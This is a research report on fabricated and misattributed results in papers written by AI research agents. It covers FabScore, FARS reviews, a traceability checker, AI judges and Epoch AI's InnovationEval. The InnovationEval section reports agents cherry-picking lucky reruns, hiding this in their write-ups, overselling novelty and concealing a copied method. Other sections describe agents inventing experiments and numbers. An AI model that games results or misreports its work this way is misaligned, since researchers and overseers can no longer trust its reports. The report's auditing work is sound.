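Acceptance was still a poor guarantee that a paper was free of fabrication. FabScore found fabrications in more than half of the accepted papers with available code, and the true share is probably higher because FabScore misses some.

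### Logs, code and new runs

Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with stored files, 10.2% conflicted with a new run, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible. In one FARS paper, for example, a table reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the project's results file recorded 2.2, so the mistake could be found without running an experiment.

Claims are rerun only if the stored files don't settle them, so these shares don't mean that logs are eight times as good as reruns at exposing false numbers. Rerunning the FARS project's code might well have produced the same 2.2, but the results file had already exposed the error.

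The instructions for the execution stage further reduce the number of new runs by requiring the agent to reuse existing outputs whenever these are sufficient for the claim. Even a claim that enters this stage may therefore be checked only against a stored file.

Chen and colleagues ran everything on a server with one powerful graphics processor, an H200. An experiment that needs days of training on several such processors is hard to repeat there, and if the stored files are also inconclusive, the claim is classed as unverifiable. The 28.8% of claims that FabScore could not decide may include some false numbers that a long rerun would have exposed.

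The 10.2%, or 21 claims, therefore measures what new runs added after the checks that needed less computing, on experiments that one machine could handle. A fair comparison would apply each check separately to the same claims. The figures do support looking through saved files before starting new runs, because this takes little computing time and settled most of the cases where only the reported number was wrong.

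Those cases were a minority. Data and experiment fabrications outnumbered result fabrications by 1,273 to 206, and someone who reads the code can see their main causes, such as typed-in values, wrong formulas and skipped steps. The real imbalance is probably even greater than these counts. When the experts disagreed with Claude Code about the type of fabrication, it had usually noticed a conflict with a log and looked no further. In 18 of the 142 confirmed cases, it reported a wrong result where the experts traced the fault to the experiment itself.

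## FARS: 166 papers reviewed with their code and logs open

FARS, the Fully Automated Research System, did best in the claim-by-claim audit by Chen and colleagues. Its developer, Analemma, had people review most of its papers, and these reviewers could open the code, logs and raw results behind each one. Ratings were much lower in reviews that reported an integrity problem, such as an invented number. Perhaps the papers with false content were also weak in other ways, in which case ordinary peer review would filter out many of them. But the reviewers may also have given low ratings because of what they found in the files.

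### Seventeen days of automated research

Analemma is based in Shanghai. Its founders were core members of the team behind MOSS, a language model from Fudan University, according to GMT8 Press' *Fudan MOSS team core members release a brand new multi-agent system* (2026). The company started FARS on February 12, 2026, and ran it for 417 hours. Analemma gave FARS nine broad topics, such as memory in AI agents, but FARS could choose its own questions, and 94 of its 166 papers fell outside those topics.

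The run cost about $186,000 in computing and model fees, or about $1,120 per paper. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours on average. Since a full experiment could take hours or days, it must have run many projects at once.

Analemma streamed the run publicly and released the hypotheses, plans, code, logs, drafts and finished papers. It kept the weak papers and negative results in the collection, so the 166 papers are a better guide to FARS's usual output than the three AI Scientist-v2 workshop papers are to that system's, since each of those was the best of several attempts.

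FARS writes a plan before it starts experiments, and its software labels each computing task with the plan item it serves. An auditor can use these labels to look for planned experiments that never ran. As soon as a task finishes, the system saves its output under version control, which keeps a dated copy of every change. If an agent later altered a result to suit the paper, the history should show it.

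FARS's writing stage is designed to prevent fabrication like that in Jr. AI Scientist, whose writing agent made up extra experiments when a reviewer asked for them. An analysis agent first reviews the plan and results and decides what the paper can claim. It writes a blueprint linking each central claim to the experiments and files that support it, and plots the data by running scripts on saved outputs. A separate writing agent drafts the text from the blueprint. Finally, the system checks the numbers in the draft against the source files and looks for overstated claims.

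These measures probably help, though newer models may also have contributed to FARS's good result in the audit. Even with the measures in place, the audit found a few mismatches.

### Reviewers with access to the files

Analemma advertised for volunteer reviewers on social media and received 583 applications. It selected 88 people with reviewing experience, mostly PhD students, and 55 of them wrote the 282 reviews in the analysis. Reviewers picked papers that matched their interests. They covered 140 of the 166 papers and left 26 without a review. Among the reviewed papers, 45 had one reviewer, 48 had two and 47 had three.

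The review form followed ICLR 2026's, with an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 6 marks acceptance. Analemma adapted the standard to FARS's short papers. It told reviewers not to mark a paper down for being brief, and to treat a careful experiment that refuted its hypothesis as a full contribution.

The average rating was only 3.17. Reviewers gave a 0 or a 2 in half of the reviews, a 6 in 17.7%, and never anything higher. Only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers averaged a 6, as did 14 papers with just one reviewer. Reviewers criticised the experiments in 92.9% of reviews, most often for covering too few datasets or settings.

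Analemma also required an integrity audit, in which reviewers compared the manuscript with the project's files and looked for eight types of failure. It told them to flag fabrication, hidden manipulation and claims that the files contradicted, but not ordinary weaknesses or small rounding differences. A language model later sorted the written comments by type:

| Type of failure | Example | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews with a flag |
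|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | Leaving out unfavourable runs | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistency | Different numbers in the abstract and a table | 37 | 19 |
| Poor language or reasoning | Confident statements in place of evidence | 31 | 4 |
| Invented method or baseline | The paper describes one model and the code runs another | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated result | A number that contradicts the logs or has no source | 21 | 16 |
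| Invented citation | A reference that does not exist | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical error | A proof with an unjustified step | 7 | 3 |
| False claim of novelty | An established result presented as new | 5 | 1 |

A review can appear in several rows, and its flag may be for a different problem from the one named in the row. In total, 47 reviews (16.7%) contained a flag, covering 39 papers (27.9% of those reviewed).

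Of the 22 reviews that described an invented method or baseline, 20 carried a flag, which suggests that reviewers took the problem seriously once they had found it. This doesn't support Analemma's conclusion that the audit reliably caught the most serious failures, because the number that reviewers missed is unknown, as it is for FabScore.

Reviewers appear to have missed a good deal. They raised 47 flags across 39 papers, so at most eight papers can have received flags from more than one person, though most papers in the study had two or three reviewers. Some of the 39 had only one reviewer, and reviewers may also have disagreed about what deserved a flag.

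The reviewers' effort probably varied too. Analemma discarded two submissions, one that duplicated a review of another paper and one about a paper that FARS had not written. In 210 of the 282 reviews (74.5%), the reviewer reported using a language model, mainly to polish the wording or to summarise. Analemma treats the judgments as human, but a reviewer who relied on a model's summary could easily have missed a detail that needed checking in the logs.

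Analemma recruited the reviewers, wrote the standard and analysed the results of its own system, so this was not an independent evaluation. The ratings were low, however, so there is little sign that the company arranged a flattering result. It has released all the reviews except six whose reviewers objected, and outsiders can repeat most of the analysis.

### Why flagged papers had low ratings

The share of reviews with a flag falls steadily as the rating rises. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

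| Overall rating | Reviews | Reviews with an integrity flag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 27 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 9 | 10.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |

The groups with ratings of 0 and 6 are small, but the difference between them is too large to be explained by chance. Assuming the reviews are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 63% for a rating of 0 and 0.4% to 10% for a rating of 6.

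Analemma infers from the pattern that integrity problems are concentrated in the system's weakest papers. This is plausible, since an agent that handles its experiments carelessly may also write a confused paper. If Analemma is right, a conference could reject many of the papers with false content without opening any code.

A reviewer who looks for the main result in the files and doesn't find it is unlikely to recommend acceptance, however good the paper looked before. Analemma's standard largely ruled out such a recommendation, since a high score required a central claim supported by the available evidence. Someone who saw only the PDF might have given the same paper a 6.

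Reviewers would not have had to change their ratings by much to produce the whole pattern. The average rating in the 47 reviews with a flag was

(10 × 0 + 27 × 2 + 9 × 4 + 1 × 6) ÷ 47 ≈ 2.0,

and in the other 235 it was

(13 × 0 + 94 × 2 + 79 × 4 + 49 × 6) ÷ 235 ≈ 3.4.

The gap of 1.4 points is less than one step on the rating scale. Even if integrity problems had nothing to do with how good a paper looked, reviewers could have produced this gap by lowering their rating one step in about seven out of ten cases where they raised a flag. When several people rated the same paper, the highest and lowest ratings were 2 points apart on average.

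Reviewers may also have searched more thoroughly in papers they already disliked. Their average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when they gave a paper a 0 and 3.46 when they gave it a 6, which is consistent with this explanation. But finding a false number would also make a reviewer more confident that a paper was bad.

The study cannot separate these explanations because every reviewer had access to the files. Analemma could have randomly assigned some reviewers to see only the manuscripts, or asked each reviewer for one rating before opening the files and another afterwards. The first ratings would have shown whether the flagged papers already looked weak, and any change would have shown how much the files affected the reviewers' judgment.

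The released reviews allow a rougher test. When one reviewer flagged a paper and another did not, the second reviewer's rating indicates how the paper looked to someone who saw no serious problem. If those ratings are also low, the papers were probably weak even apart from the flagged problems. The test is imperfect because a strict reviewer may both search harder for problems and give lower scores.

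One paper received good ratings even though one reviewer raised concerns about the project's files. The paper proposed a way to choose which layers of a language model should keep full attention, meaning that they can still use the whole of a long text. Its three ratings were 6, 6 and 4, among the best in the collection. At least one of the 6s came from a reviewer who did not raise those concerns. Analemma later posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv, after a human integrity check that did not change the results.

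The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the PDF, has also scored FARS papers. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of how people can oversee systems like FARS, used 103 of the papers and their public reviews from PaperReview.ai, the website that runs this reviewer. Analemma reports that the reviewer gave FARS papers an average of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from people. People may have given lower scores because they had the code and logs, but the difference could equally come from the model scoring more generously than people do.

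A more informative check would be whether the AI reviewer gave lower scores to the papers that people flagged. Even then, a negative result would mean little, because the AI reviewer is poor at telling good papers from bad. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to score 200 human-written ICLR papers. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones on average, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in the human reviewers' scores.

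The same study comes closer to the missing comparison, though with other papers. Zhang and colleagues had three general-purpose coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code) write 117 computer science papers with light guidance. The Stanford reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript, and then the three agents reviewed it with access to the code and logs. Two of the researchers also compared each paper with its files.

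| Agent that wrote the papers | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Claude Code's papers had the highest manuscript scores but six times the mismatch rate of Codex's. An editor who relied on the scores would have preferred Claude Code's papers to the more faithful ones from Codex. Kimi Code's papers had the lowest scores and the most mismatches, as one would expect if false content and weak papers go together.

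Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could see the files, and they fell about twice as much for the two agents with more mismatches. This suggests that reviewers mark papers down for the mismatches they find. But Codex's papers had hardly any mismatches and still lost 0.42 points, so part of the drop must have other causes. The two sets of reviews used different reviewers and instructions, and reviewers may also have seen from the files how few experiments an agent had run.

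Some independent evidence supports the idea that weaker papers contain more false content. Rejected papers at Agents4Science had more fabrications than accepted ones, although reviewers there rarely commented on the code. Both effects probably contributed to the pattern in the FARS reviews. If so, reviewers who saw only the manuscripts would filter out fewer of the flawed papers than the drop from 43.5% to 2.0% suggests.

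### What the 27.9% and the 10% count

People flagged 27.9% of the FARS papers they reviewed, while FabScore found a fabrication in three of the 30 papers in its sample (10%). With a sample that small, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The two audits also looked for different things.

Chen and colleagues counted only mismatches in numbers and figures, while Analemma's reviewers could also flag an invented reference, a faulty proof or an unfair comparison. Fabricated results and invented methods are the closest match to FabScore's definition. Between 20 and 36 of the flagged reviews described at least one of these, depending on how many described both. That is 7% to 13% of all reviews, much closer to FabScore's 10%, although FabScore's figure is a share of papers.

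A paper with three reviewers also had three chances to be flagged, whereas FabScore checked each paper once and probably missed many fabrications. The human figure also depends on where reviewers drew the line between a violation and a weakness. Counting every review that described one of the eight types of failure would raise the share of reviews from 16.7% to 44.0%.

The FARS paper "Cap-and-Spill" illustrates a problem that checking the numbers can miss. It concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each token, a short piece of text, to a few of many smaller networks called experts. When the experts run on different graphics processors, the software has to reserve space for the tokens it sends, and the standard method reserves enough for the worst case, 43 tokens per expert. FARS proposed sending up to 16 tokens first and any overflow in another round, and reported that this was faster.

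In *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, Mao (2026) describes reading the paper and doubting where the gain came from. The overflow round would need room for the remaining 27 tokens, so the two rounds together would take up as much space as before. Mao asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review the released code with these doubts in mind.

According to the model, the whole gain came from a badly written baseline. The standard method's code made the CPU and GPU wait for each other 17 times, compared with 4 for the new method, and reserved and copied memory unnecessarily. The overflow round had room for only 16 tokens instead of 27, so some tokens could be dropped without warning.

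Mao does not report running the code, and the model may have been biased towards confirming the doubts it was given. If the model's analysis is right, the reported times could still match the logs exactly, and an audit that checked only those numbers would pass them. An auditor who compared the method with the code could find the missing space for overflow tokens. Recognising the unfair comparison would also require knowing how a competent programmer would have written the baseline.

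## Real numbers attached to the wrong experiment

A misattributed number comes from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the paper names. These errors are hard for an auditor to catch because a search of the agent's files will usually find the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how common they are in the papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open research problems.

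Lee and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, judge the 135 papers with access to their code and logs. It failed 114 of them on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers they checked did exist in the agents' files, though not as the result the paper described. Readers could easily conclude instead that the agents had made up most of their results, because Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest".

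### What the 114 papers failed on

The judge grades each paper four times against a list of about 18 integrity criteria. A paper passes only if it meets every criterion in at least three of the four gradings. Even an agent that met each of 18 criteria 90% of the time would meet all of them in about 15% of its papers (0.9^18), if the failures were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of its criteria and passed on 4 of its 15 papers.

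Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through all 540 gradings and grouped the criteria by what they test:

| What the criterion tests | Share failed |
|---|---|
| The code does what the paper describes | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The work follows the method stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
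| The paper reports baselines honestly | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
| The results are not typed in | 1% |

In typical failures, a paper claims 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten random seeds when the agent ran nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the write-ups drifted from the work and that overt cheating was rare. This seems fair for the training rounds, but the judge also recorded false claims of completed work in 68 papers, half of the total, and some of those may be more serious than a miscount. The low figure for selective reporting also includes only the cases the judge noticed.

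### 256 numbers checked by hand

To see where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and compared each with the agent's files. The annotators called a number "traceable" if a result file gave that value for the quantity in the sentence or table. If the value occurred only for something else, they called it "wrong source", and if nothing in the files supported it, "not found". They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211:

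| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 |
| Wrong source | 47 |
| Not found | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the files under another description. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had approved. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81%. Their results also imply that between a quarter and a third of the numbers in such papers lack support.

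The wrong-source numbers followed a few patterns:

| What the paper reported | Where the value was |
|---|---|
| A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's result |
| An average error over three seeds | One seed's result, or a different kind of error |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum operations | A line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

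The six "not found" numbers are not necessarily invented either. Some came from earlier literature, and others look like values the agent worked out while writing and never saved.

Two members of the research team did the labelling, and they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled. That was after the first annotator revised four labels that an AI-assisted review had found to break the written rules. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.75 before those revisions and 0.89 after. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The true share of unsupported numbers may therefore be somewhat higher than the labelled share.

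### Why a matching value proves little

The obvious automated test is to search the agent's output for the reported value. In the two samples used for evaluation, this test accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It can't catch a number taken from the wrong source, because such a number is by definition somewhere in the files.

Chance matches are also very common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took each reported number in the first sample of papers, shifted it by seven units in its last decimal place, and searched for the altered value. About 87% of the altered values matched something. A research agent can save a huge number of values, many of them close together.

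This high rate of chance matches also weakens the four-in-five finding. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 46 might still have matched something in the files, nearly as many as the 47 wrong-source numbers the annotators found. The comparison is rough, since values close to real results probably match more often than arbitrary ones. But we cannot conclude that an agent copied a number from the files just because it appears in them.

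The evidence for misattribution is stronger when the two matching numbers measure the same thing. A reported fidelity of 0.9992 very probably came from the baseline, whose fidelity was recorded as 0.99920. The multiplier of 1.57 matches a timing line, which could just as well be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the wrong-source numbers matched unrelated lines like this, so misattribution probably accounts for most of them, though the exact share is less certain than the 81% figure suggests.

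### How the checker decides

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker to test the labels around a matching value. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it gives the same result every time.

The checker reads the paper's source text and extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit. It also extracts the surrounding 160 characters for a number in a sentence, or the row label, column header and caption for a number in a table. It accepts only result files and logs as evidence, and excludes bulk data such as long lists of raw measurements.

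A recorded value *u* matches a reported value *v* if it rounds to *v* at the precision given in the paper:

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10^(−*d*),

where *d* is the number of decimal places in *v*. For percentages, the checker also tries 100*u*, so that a recorded 0.913 can match 91.3%.

It then scores every match by counting shared words:

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| ÷ (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

Here *C* is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words attached to the recorded value, such as its label, its row and its file name. |*C* ∩ *E*| is the number of words in both sets, |*C* ∪ *E*| the number in at least one, and |*C*| the number in *C*. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no words. Dividing by the size of the combined set stops a long label from scoring well just because it has many words. The claim's score, *S*, is the highest *s* among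 its matches.

Finally, the checker repeats the procedure with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different value. They lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below the reported value in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If *n* decoys score at least as high as the real claim, then

*p* = (1 + *n*) ÷ 11.

*p* is about 0.09 if the real value beats all ten decoys and 0.18 if it fails to beat one of them, so a limit of 0.1 requires it to beat all ten.

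| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certified | *S* is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1 |
| Unattributed | The value matches, but the claim fails at least one of these two tests |
| Untraced | The value matches nothing outside the bulk data |

One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two recorded values matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. The annotators also judged it traceable.

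Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that used raw sensor data. The value matched 24 entries, but none of them recorded that result. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the claim unattributed. The annotators labelled it "wrong source". A search for the value alone would have accepted both claims.

The checker can still be fooled when the right and wrong experiments have similar labels. Suppose the leaf-disease paper reports 91.3% for the task with ten diseases, but the number comes from the easier task with two. If the sentence and the entry each have five meaningful words and differ only in "ten" and "two", they share four words out of six, and the score is

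4 ÷ (√6 × √5) ≈ 0.73,

far above the threshold. The correct result, 86.4%, is too far away to be one of the decoys, which run from 90.3% to 92.3%. The checker never asks whether a better-labelled entry contains a different value, so it would probably certify the wrong number.

### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers in the hand-labelled sample, and the annotators judged 78 of those 85 traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they could not have tuned the thresholds to the labels. In a second set of papers, drawn after all development had finished, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable.

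The word score and the decoys protect against different errors. The word score alone was right for 92% of the numbers it accepted, but it accepted 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values. Adding the decoys cut that share to 1.3%, so they would matter most if an agent invented a number that happened to match a plausible entry.

But the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper, and of the 126 labelled numbers it did not certify, 80 were still traceable. In a paper with 100 numbers, it might leave 77 uncertified. At the rate in the second set of papers, about 44 of those would be traceable, so a journal that treated all 77 as false would be wrong about most of them.

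The checker fails to certify some sound numbers for fairly mundane reasons. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of these. For 13, the score fell just short, typically because the sentence also contained words about other numbers. Another six came from dense grids of similar results, where a decoy matched equally well. For the other 18, the checker ranked the wrong entry higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. An agent that labels its results clearly will therefore pass more easily than one that does equally honest work but labels it badly.

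### An AI verifier on the same numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries for each number, and asked it to choose a label. They compared it with the checker on 129 numbers that they had not used for tuning:

| Method | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of all traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
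| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| AI verifier | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

The AI verifier and the checker are right equally often when they accept a number, but the verifier accepts far more numbers, so it also accepts more unsupported ones. Of the 211 numbers, 53 were unsupported. The verifier accepted 19 of these and the checker accepted seven. All 19 were wrong-source numbers, so the verifier was good at detecting when nothing supported a claim and much worse at detecting when a plausible entry described something else.

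It is sensible to use both the checker and the verifier, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest. When the two agree, an auditor can be fairly confident about where the number came from. When the verifier labelled a number "traceable" that the checker had left open, the label was correct 80% of the time, which is good enough for deciding what a person should look at first. However, the two methods are not fully independent, because the checker's search supplied the entries that the verifier read.

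Word matching also worked better than comparing the texts by general meaning, a common alternative. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried that alternative with a small language model and tuned the threshold for similar precision, it certified only 21 of the 129 numbers. Labels in result files depend on exact terms. For example, the labels for a standard deviation and an average may differ only by the abbreviation "std".

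### Large differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues obtained checker results for 14,577 numbers in 99 of the 135 papers. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in a GPT-6 Astra paper and 63% in a paper by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The average for each of the other seven agents was between 8% and 17%. Most of the missing papers had result files too large to process, and the comparison includes only four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers.

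Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in the hand-labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers for both Sol and the other agents. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the larger run, where the checker certified 63% of Sol's numbers. Even if all of Sol's numbers were traceable, the checker would have had to find at least 58% of them to reach that figure at its usual error rate. Its rate across the labelled papers was only 34% to 39%, after correcting for how the numbers were sampled. The checker therefore probably finds the OpenAI agents' numbers more easily, perhaps because those agents label their results more clearly. If so, part of the gap reflects tidier files rather than more accurate papers.

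The choice of check made a large difference for Claude Opus 5.5. Its papers in this comparison met about 93% of the judge's integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge has about 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers, while these papers contain about 150 numbers each. Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline results correctly and been less careful elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of its uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but sat in crowded sentences, while others appeared in no file. With so few cases, they are right to treat uneven care as a hypothesis.

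### A second judge passes twice as many papers

GPT-6 Astra was both the benchmark's judge and the agent with the best integrity results, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 also judge 30 of the papers, using the same instructions, criteria and grading code.

The second judge, a model from a competing company, ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's agents producing the cleanest papers by a wide margin. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI's agents came first only because the official judge was biased toward its own maker.

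But the second judge passed 12 of the 30 papers, while the official judge passed six. They disagreed on eight papers, and the second judge passed seven of those. If the two judges were equally strict, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. The evidence from individual criteria is stronger. On average, the second judge failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of them per paper, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. It was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own maker, but the sample is too small to show whether this was favouritism.

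Some of the disagreement may arise because each judge can grade the same paper differently from one time to the next. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had the second judge grade most of the 30 papers only once. When Lee and colleagues had both models judge another set of 52 papers four times each, GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, and Opus 5.5 for only 69.2%. If Opus 5.5 grades a borderline paper once, a second grading can therefore easily produce a different verdict.

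*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result from a similar check on another benchmark. A second AI judge regraded 207 runs slightly more leniently than the first. The top of the ranking stayed the same, but the order in the middle was uncertain.

The figure of 114 therefore counts the papers that one particular judge failed on at least one criterion. If the second judge's changes on the 30 papers held for the whole benchmark, roughly projected, about 84 of 135 papers would fail, which is still a majority. Relaxing the rule makes less difference. If a paper needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 104 would still fail, including every paper from six of the nine agents.

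Most of these papers therefore probably misdescribe the work in some way, but it is much less certain that 114 contain invented results. Nobody has established which judge's verdicts are closer to those of a careful human auditor. Lee and colleagues compared the official judge with scientists, but they asked the scientists about the papers' aims, weaknesses and quality, not whether the numbers matched the logs.

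### Recording the source while writing

Recording where a number came from when the agent writes it down would be easier than searching for its source afterwards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values into the paper directly from result files, which they expect would remove most of the misattribution they saw. This would prevent retyping errors, but many agents in the benchmark already used commands that insert computed values, and these can just as easily insert a value from the wrong run.

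The AI research system in *ScientistOne* (2026) cites a log line for each sentence it writes that contains a number. Software then compares the number with the logged value. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the memory size of a graphics card.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because the check compares only values and allows a difference of up to 5%, so it can miss a reference to the wrong experiment. In the leaf-disease paper, the new method's 91.3% would pass even if its reference pointed to the baseline's 87%. The references would still help an auditor by showing exactly which line to read. At a larger scale, the project with 936 AI agents that Maier describes kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

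Even a perfect link would show only where a number came from. If test photographs had leaked into the leaf-disease program's training data, the checker could still certify the 91.3%, because the experiment did produce that result.

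## Results that rerun correctly and still mislead

A reported number can come from the run the paper names and still mislead readers. The agent may have repeated the experiment many times and reported the luckiest run, or the experiment may not answer its intended question. Two studies from 2026 found these problems in projects whose code worked.

### InnovationEval: inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which the research group Epoch AI tests whether agents can invent a machine learning technique as good as a recent human one. The article summarises a longer report with the same title (Owen, 2026), which Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite as an example of selective reporting.

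The agents had to devise a new method of post-training, the further training a language model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Their goal was to beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI expressed each result as a share of the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

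Sol reached 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, so Epoch AI also compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the gain that came from the method itself. This reduced Sol's result to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' own write-ups were much more positive. When the researchers reviewed the submissions and transcripts, they found that both agents had repeatedly run nearly identical trainings. Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. Luck alone can then make a useless method look good. Both agents recognised in their transcripts that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved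 copies of the model. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, while Sol did not mention them in its own.

Owen and Bye say this behaviour is probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They do not settle how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

Both write-ups also oversold the novelty of the methods. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the existing work that the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye say these descriptions were not directly untrue, so an audit like FabScore, which looks for mismatches between a paper and its files, could have passed much of this material.

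Epoch AI got access to newer models before it finished the study, and these models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not mention. Rerunning the code could confirm the score but not show where the idea came from. The evidence for that was in the record of Astra's work, which included a search for "SDPO" in the code it had been given. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and then presented another change as its main novelty, even though that change contributed little to its score. Repeating the original experiment would not reveal this, but an auditor could test such a claim by rerunning the experiment without the change.

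InnovationEval is so far a very small study. It has one human method as its target and two models that had to work without knowing that method, so its results are weak evidence of how agents would do on other research problems.

### Why a rerun can miss the selection

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset exaggerates a method more than choosing one run for all of them. Suppose an agent trains a model ten times on each of four datasets, and the scores on each vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will on average lie about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the agent picks the best run for each dataset, the average across the four is too high by about

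1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points.

If the agent instead picks the one set of runs with the best average across the four datasets, the error is about

1.54 × 2 ÷ √4 ≈ 1.5 points,

because good and bad luck partly cancel out within each set. Separate selection removes this protection, since every dataset contributes its own lucky result. (Both figures assume that luck on one dataset is independent of luck on another.)

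As with the leaf paper's best of 20 runs, retraining with the original seeds will not reveal the selection. The scores should be the same, apart from any small differences caused by GPU calculations that vary between runs. Retesting the four saved models will not reveal it either.

Fresh seeds can expose the selection, but one new run may not be enough. A new run will fall below the reported score 10 times out of 11 if that score was the best of ten, but also half the time if the agent ran the experiment only once, so one lower score is weak evidence. With one new run on each of the four datasets, the chance that all four fall short is about 68% after selection and 6% without it. This test is much more informative, but the auditor has to do four training runs.

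Retraining with new seeds does not always expose a misleading result. An agent may try many settings and keep those with the highest test score, which may happen to suit the particular questions in the test. Every new training run with those settings can then benefit from the same coincidence, whatever the seed. To remove this effect, the auditor needs test questions that were not used to choose the settings.

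| What the auditor does | If the agent chose among near-identical runs | If the agent chose among different settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the saved model again | Same score | Same score |
| Retrains with the original seed | Same or nearly the same score | Same or nearly the same score |
| Retrains with new seeds | Score tends to fall | Score may fall only partly |
| Retrains with new seeds and uses new test data | Score tends to fall | Score tends to fall |

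Testing the saved model on new data, without retraining it, evaluates that model rather than the training method. One of ten near-identical training runs may really have produced a better model than the others, and that model may also do well on new questions. Someone who only wants to use the model would be right to pick it. But its success doesn't show that the method is better, because the next person to use the method should expect an average result.

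An auditor can see the selection in the full run history without any new training. They can average all the scores, compare that average with the baseline and check whether the baseline had as many attempts. If the agent had also run the baseline ten times and kept the best score, luck would have helped both results about equally.

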